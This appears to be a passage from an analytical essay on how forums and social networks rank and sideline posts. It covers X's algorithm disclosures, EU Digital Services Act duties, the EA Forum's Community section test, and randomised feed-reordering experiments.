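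Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Leibniz-HBI) in Hamburg, argued in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the new version of X's code, released in January, was less transparent than it looked. Earlier code had openly shown a preference for Musk's posts, he wrote, along with measurements that distinguished Republicans from Democrats. In the new version, the preferences were in the trained model, which had learned that posts with many likes, replies and reposts interest people. He wrote that populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of these reactions by provoking anger, so Musk no longer needed programmers to write his outlook into the code.

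The general argument is strong. An operator that trains a model on engagement and likes the result can keep it without ever writing down a preference. An operator that notices a bias in its labels and doesn't fix it lets its preferences in the same way. Wiedemann inferred his more specific claim, that the model favours right-wing content, from how right-wing accounts usually perform. X hadn't released the trained model, so he couldn't have tested the claim on it.

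The later releases also showed that many of X's preferences were in the code after all. X chose a weight of −234 for a report, and it quadrupled the usual weight of a predicted reply for original posts from accounts that the viewer follows and that follow the viewer back. The trained model estimates what people will do, and the weights determine how much each predicted action counts. Publishing the weights therefore reveals important preferences even if the model stays secret.

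Wiedemann's argument fits LessWrong's front-page classifier better than it now fits X. The classifier learned from several moderators and has no published weights for timelessness or politics that someone could dispute. A prompted model falls between the two, because the operator could publish its plain-language instructions at any time, but the model's own associations stay hidden unless someone tests for them.

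### What EU law requires of a forum

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, makes some disclosure compulsory. Three of its articles are relevant here.

Article 14 requires operators to describe in their terms and conditions, in clear language, any restrictions they place on what users post. The description must include their moderation tools and the roles of algorithms and human reviewers. Operators must also apply the restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately.

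Article 17 covers individual decisions. When a site restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the site's terms, the operator must give the author a clear and specific statement of reasons. Demotion counts as a restriction. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, the term the post broke and why, and how to contest the decision.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers recommender systems, which the law defines broadly enough to include a list sorted by karma and age. Platforms must explain the main parameters that determine what people see, why some matter more than others, and any options users have for changing them.

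Articles 14 and 17 have no exemption for small sites. Article 27 generally exempts enterprises with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The relevant figures for the EA Forum would be those of the Centre for Effective Altruism as a whole, not just those of the few people who run the site.

The DSA may not cover a charity's forum. It applies to foreign sites only if they have a substantial connection to the EU, such as a significant number of users there, and being reachable from Europe isn't enough. It also covers only services normally provided for payment. Courts have read that to include sites funded by advertising, but it is less clear whether it includes a free forum that a charity funds from donations.

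#### Does a topic label need a statement of reasons?

Even if the law applies, Article 17 covers only restrictions imposed because a post was illegal or incompatible with the operator's terms. Taking a post out of the main list clearly reduces its visibility, but an operator can answer that the post is welcome on the site and the Community label only determines where it appears. If every ranking decision needed a statement of reasons, a forum would have to write to authors each time a newer post ranked above theirs.

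The DSA defines terms and conditions broadly, as all the clauses that govern the relationship between a site and its users, whatever the site calls them. So if a forum's rules reserve the main list for certain posts and a moderator takes a post off that list because it doesn't qualify, the moderator is arguably enforcing those terms against the post. The argument is stronger if the author chose a category for the post and the moderator overruled it.

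In July 2024 an Amsterdam court found that X had broken Article 17 by limiting the visibility of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, without properly telling him why. X's software had flagged a post connected with his criticism of a proposed EU law on child abuse material as a possible violation of X's rules. The case therefore doesn't settle how Article 17 applies when a site only assigns a topic to a post.

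An ordinary topic label probably doesn't trigger the duty to explain. An operator that openly demotes a post for being inflammatory, under a term against inflammatory posts, owes the author an explanation, but it may not owe one if it achieves the same thing with a topic label. The law therefore gives operators one more reason to express a preference about controversy as a rule about subject matter.

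Article 17 would still be a good model for a forum to follow voluntarily. Kulveit had to complain in public to learn that a language model had probably applied the label, and which of the four tests it had relied on. Under Article 17, he would have learned this when he got the label.

Article 27 would add less, because a forum could comply by explaining that it ranks posts by karma and age, that it moves community posts to another section, and that readers can change some of this. The wording of a classifier's prompt is probably too detailed to count as a main parameter, so the prompt could include a clause about scandals that the terms don't mention.

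### The Commission's case on X

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, opened proceedings against X in December 2023. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 it opened a case about Grok and extended the 2023 proceedings to cover X's recommender system, including the switch to a Grok-based ranker.

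In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the law, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The plan was meant to reverse violations, so it probably covered the matters behind the fine and not the recommender, on which the Commission had made no finding. As of early December, the recommender inquiry still appears to be open.

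TikTok's case has moved further. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (November 2026) sets out the preliminary view that TikTok's recommender breaks the law by drawing people into "rabbit holes". TikTok can still contest this, but the finding shows that the Commission is willing to challenge how a feed works as well as what the company discloses about it.

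These cases rest mainly on duties to assess and reduce risks to society, which apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they won't help an author on a small forum. They may not help critics on X much either, because whether a feed treats critics fairly is highly contested. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, discussed sexualised images of children that people had made with Grok. She asked what anyone could expect from regulators on more contested material if they couldn't enforce the law there.

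The European Commission can order X to hand over internal documents, while other outsiders have had to rely on X's public code. In January 2025 it requested documents on the recommender system and recent changes to it. If X ever has to disclose what it tells Grok to count as quality, it will probably be to a regulator, which may not be free to publish the answer.

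## What sidelining does to readers and authors

Even if a site published every prompt and threshold, its authors wouldn't know how many readers they had lost because of a label, or whether those readers were better off. The most direct evidence on these effects comes from the EA Forum's test of its Community section in early 2023. Researchers have run much better experiments on large social networks, but those studied political hostility rather than criticism of institutions.

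### The month-long test

Lizka and colleagues reported in March that total engagement was 7% lower during the test than in the previous month, and that engagement with Community posts was 8% lower. Community posts therefore kept almost the same share of engagement. If their share was 33.3% before the test, it was 33.0% during it.

The staff had wanted to make room for other subjects, but on the same assumption, engagement with everything else fell by about 6.5%. They used these figures mostly as sanity checks and relied more on what people told them, in at least 20 interviews and 45 responses to a short survey. Respondents rated the change from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). These counts follow from the percentages that the staff published:

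| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 10 |

Of the 45 people who answered, 73% gave the change a 5 or higher and 16% gave it a 3 or lower. That is a good result among these respondents, but they chose to take part, and some were interviewed at the movement's own conferences. Anyone who had left the Forum because of the change was unlikely to fill in the survey, and readers can't report missing a post they never saw. Even if the sample had been random, the true share giving the change a 5 or higher could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 84%.

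A bigger problem with the engagement figures is that the test had no control group. Joshua Blake, a user, pointed out that a month-to-month comparison can't show what caused a change. Scandals were becoming less frequent after the winter, which would have reduced Community reading anyway. But a TIME article about the community also came out around then, and the Forum's discussion of it had 159 comments when the staff wrote their report.

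The 8% drop could therefore hide a large effect in either direction. If the news alone would have raised Community engagement by 20%, the section cut it by about 23%. If the news alone would have lowered it by 15%, the section raised it by about 8%.

JP Addison, who worked on the Forum's software, replied that the team had good tools for randomised tests and under-used them. The team had been "quite tempted" to run one on a specific part of the March changes. Such a test has limits on a forum, because both groups take part in the same discussions. If one group stops commenting on a post, the other also finds a quieter thread. A test would still have shown whether the section changed what each person read.

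The staff began collapsing the section by default only after the test, so neither the survey nor the engagement figures cover the collapsed layout. They said they might undo the change if engagement with the section dropped noticeably.

The Forum's staff had thought the loss of important conversations was the most likely reason to undo the whole change, but they were reassured to find that Community posts were still consistently the most viewed on the site. That is decent evidence about big stories, but a story in TIME will reach the Forum's regulars wherever the site puts it. A careful post about a small charity's accounts doesn't have that advantage, and the staff didn't report whether such posts had lost readers.

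### How readers could feel freer while engagement barely moved

Ben Millwood, a user, noticed a tension between two things the staff reported. They said people liked the change because they spent less time on posts they didn't think they should be reading, but they also answered worries about neglected posts by saying that the time spent hadn't really gone down. Millwood asked whether people were now engaging in better ways, and if so, how a fairly uniform cut in visibility could have caused that. Nobody in the thread answered him.

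The total may hide differences between readers. Jeff Kaufman, who used to work on tests of this kind, warned in the same discussion that one heavy user can greatly affect a site's totals. In this invented example, 100 regulars read slightly more about the community after the change, and 1,000 casual readers read much less.

| | Hours each, before | Hours each, after | Total before | Total after |
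|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 regulars | 10 | 10.8 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| 1,000 casual readers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 500 | 300 |
| Everyone | | | 1,500 | 1,380 |

Total time falls by 8%, as it did on the Forum, but casual readers cut theirs by 40%. Most people would truthfully say the change had freed them, and the staff could truthfully say the discussions were continuing. But the discussions would involve a narrower group, which should worry anyone who thinks community debates need outsiders.

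People may instead have spent the same time but regretted less of it. Someone who scrolls down to the Community section has chosen to read about the community, while someone who came for a post on malaria may click on a quarrel because it was next in the list. Or the 45 respondents may have been unusual. Figures for each reader, broken down by how often they visited, would have helped to separate these explanations, but the staff published only totals.

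### The reassessment in July

In July 2023 a user asked how the staff felt about the change in retrospect, and Vaintrob replied that she was pretty happy with the change. She thought engagement with Community posts had almost certainly fallen, but there had also been less big news to discuss, which might have been the real cause. Without a control group, the staff had no good way to tell whether the drop was a reason to stop collapsing the section.

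Growth in the Forum's total engagement hours had stalled too. Vaintrob suggested that people might be tired, disenchanted with the movement, spending more time on Twitter or LessWrong, or busy with AI. She also suggested that the section might have discouraged people who wrote important Community posts, and that losing them might have reduced engagement with everything else.

Vaintrob felt that the Forum had become healthier, citing the share of karma that came from downvotes and how often moderators had to warn or ban people. A commenter replied that a run of scandals would raise both measures, so an improvement since the winter might only reflect calmer topics. Vaintrob agreed that she mostly hadn't been comparing the Forum with its state before FTX collapsed, and she didn't know whether things would have calmed down without the section.

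Her most interesting evidence was a rough comparison of posts she had chosen for the Forum's email digest, which she treated as meeting a similar minimum standard of quality. Among those she hadn't placed near the top, the Community posts averaged about 100 karma and the others about 80. She called this bad and subjective data, and said the scores varied a lot.

The comparison suggests that good labelled posts could still collect votes, so authors who wrote for karma had little reason to stop. But the digest sends readers to the posts it lists, wherever they are on the site, and Vaintrob sometimes included a post partly because its karma was high. Both would make a loss of votes harder to see. The comparison would also leave out any labelled post that dropped out of view before anyone noticed it. Vaintrob gave no figures from before the section existed. If Community posts had averaged 160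 karma then and other posts 80, the label would have removed most of the Community posts' lead.

Vaintrob had tracked some topics that people were discussing privately but not on the Forum. Most of them came up on the Forum during Strategy Fortnight, an event that encouraged people to post about the movement's direction. Comparing private topics with Forum posts is a better check on missed conversations than counting views, because it starts from what people wanted to talk about. But it covers only what one staff member had heard, and some of those topics might have stayed private without the event.

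### Longer in view, but to whom?

In the 2025 discussion of Kulveit's complaint, the labeller who didn't see the label as relegating posts argued that it might help some of them, because a quieter section keeps them visible for longer. Cheng agreed that posts weren't losing out in practice, and noted that many of the highest-karma posts were still Community posts. One user had told her, possibly as a joke, that they went straight to that section when they visited.

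She also wrote that newcomers would probably be less likely to see these posts, and that this was intentional, because the staff thought them less relevant to newcomers. Both claims can be true. Suppose the Forum gets 1,000 visits a day, half from logged-in regulars and half from logged-out visitors. Suppose also that a post lasts one day in the main list, where everyone sees it, or three days in the Community section, which regulars open on half of their visits and logged-out visitors open on 5% of theirs.

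| | Views in the main list | Views in the Community section |
|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 500 | 750 |
| Logged-out visitors | 500 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 825 |

The post loses 17.5% of its views overall and 85% of its views from logged-out visitors. Regulars account for more views than before, but many of their 750 views come from the same people returning on the second and third days, so the number of regulars who see the post may not have grown.

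How much sidelining matters to an author depends on whom they want to reach. A critic who wants an organisation's staff to respond may do quite well in the Community section, since those staff are probably regulars, but one who wants to warn potential donors or job applicants will do much worse. The forum's staff are probably right that most community posts matter less to newcomers, but evidence that an organisation treats its employees badly is more useful to someone who hasn't joined it yet.

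### Experiments that reorder people's feeds

Researchers can run randomised tests on large social networks without the companies' help. Volunteers install a browser extension that rearranges the posts on a page before the volunteers see them.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested something close to sidelining. A language model checked political posts on X for eight features, including hostility to the other party, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four counted as hostile. For one group, a browser extension moved every hostile post further down the feed, where people could still reach it by scrolling. For another group, it added more hostile posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had been careful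 not to remove anything, because of possible concerns about censorship.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day experiment. Their feeds were normal for the first three days. Demoting the hostile posts cut people's exposure to them by 91%. Afterwards, the group whose feeds demoted these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. The group that saw more hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees colder than its own control group. Both differences were only just statistically significant.

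People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger, on a 100-point scale, while using X, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. This somewhat supports the EA Forum staff's belief that hostile discussions put people on edge, although the effect on mood seems brief. In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, a press summary of the version *Science* published in 2025, Beckwith notes that nobody knows whether the warmer feelings last.

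Across all the groups, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. An operator could probably use the same method to make readers feel warmer towards an institution without many of them realising. Warmer feelings wouldn't show whether readers had been spared pointless abuse or had missed a real problem. Piccardi and colleagues chose posts for their hostility, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of moving down a calm post that presents evidence of wrongdoing. That might leave readers worse informed without changing their mood.

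A larger and longer experiment found similarly small effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points out of 100. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the sites.

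One of the five rankings lowered posts containing insults, moral outrage and similar qualities while raising constructive ones. It reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, a very small amount compared with how much people differ, and did not significantly worsen users' experience. A ranking that only raised constructive posts had no significant effect on polarisation. An operator might take this as a hint that promoting good posts isn't enough, though the difference between the two rankings could easily be chance.

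Moral outrage is sometimes the right response. A former employee who describes how a charity covered up harassment will probably express some, and a classifier that detects outrage could demote the account along with the insults. Stray and colleagues found no effect on people's knowledge of the news. That is mildly reassuring about politics in general, but most news reaches people by several routes, whereas a forum post may be the only public account of what happened at a small organisation.

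### X's own algorithm

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the ranking X used in 2023. They randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, and 4,965 people finished the study after about seven weeks. The algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often.

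Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people follow new accounts while the algorithm is on and keep following them afterwards. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

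The results predate X's current ranking model, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences. The asymmetry still matters for forums, because an operator may assume that it can try a default and undo any harm by switching back. If readers have got used to a main list without community posts over three years, and some authors have left, putting those posts back may not revive the earlier discussion. Nobody has tested this on a forum, but the risk is a good reason to run a proper experiment before changing the default for everyone.

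### Engagement and stated values

The Forum's staff argued that people get drawn into discussions they don't endorse, and research on X supports this. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared how 715 American users rated themselves on 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, with what X showed them in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts they followed tended to reflect their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values.

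Replies seem to be an important part of the reason. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from more common reactions. The study was observational, so it can't establish this as firmly as an experiment could. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company had since given extra weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this had reduced "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

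Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that Twitter's ranking amplified posts that were hostile to other groups, and users said these posts made them feel worse. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model labelled the values in posts, and participants chose which values they wanted to see more of. Ranking posts by those choices produced an order that had no correlation with the order of participants' normal feeds.

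All of this makes it more believable that the Forum's readers sincerely regretted some of the time they spent on community disputes, but it doesn't show that a forum should rank posts by what readers say they value. Replies on X to posts that offend someone's values are often just fights, whereas much of the purpose of an expert forum is to reply to people one disagrees with. A page that matched effective altruists' stated values would put critics of those values at the bottom. Epstein told 404 Media that he considered such "value echo chambers" a serious danger. Stanford HAI reports that the Stanford team also suggested raising posts that appeal to shared values across a divide, which would at least leave room for critics who argue from the movement's own principles.

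### What authors do

Kulveit is the clearest case of an author reacting to the label, which the staff later removed. He withdrew his essay in protest, so the Forum's readers lost access to it for a time. He also planned to cut the essay's links, which would have deprived readers of some of its references.

According to Vaintrob, who listed the section's downsides in July 2023, other authors were also sometimes sad to find their posts there. She also worried that the staff had implied a view she didn't endorse about which posts were valuable. She didn't say how many authors had complained, or whether any had stopped writing.

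*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an experiment on the social network Bluesky in which researchers assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed favoured posts that get a lot of engagement, one was chronological and one gave less weight to extreme political users. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based one increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media*.

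People who used the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. But they didn't post, like or share significantly differently, according to Northwestern University (2026). In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in how many posts and replies people wrote. The version in *Science* differs on engagement, so that finding is less secure.

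These findings come from volunteers whose browser extension rearranged the posts they saw. The volunteers' own posts reached everyone else as usual, so the findings don't show what happens to people whose posts lose readers. An EA Forum author whose post gets the Community label has a smaller audience but sees the same page as before. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test how creators would respond if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone. They suspect this effect could be larger than the ones they measured, and cite earlier work in which creators changed their behaviour to suit an algorithm.

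No one seems to have published an experiment that randomly reduced the visibility of experts' posts and measured how much they wrote afterwards. Because the Forum labels posts inconsistently, researchers could partly fill this gap by collecting borderline posts, both labelled and unlabelled, and checking how many of their authors posted again within six months. If 40% of authors with unlabelled posts and 30% of those with labelled posts did so, the researchers would need about 350 authors in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to check that the two groups were similar in other ways, such as how often the authors had posted before.

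That would still miss people who expected the label and never posted on the Forum. Some of them may have posted elsewhere instead, so researchers could check whether Forum authors published more posts about the movement on LessWrong or their own blogs, and not on the Forum, after February 2023. They could also ask members about abandoned drafts, though people may not remember their reasons accurately. Some of those drafts would have been little loss, since the staff complained partly that karma rewarded easy posts about the community. Someone would have to read the drafts to find out whether sidelining mostly discourages easy posts or difficult, well-evidenced ones.
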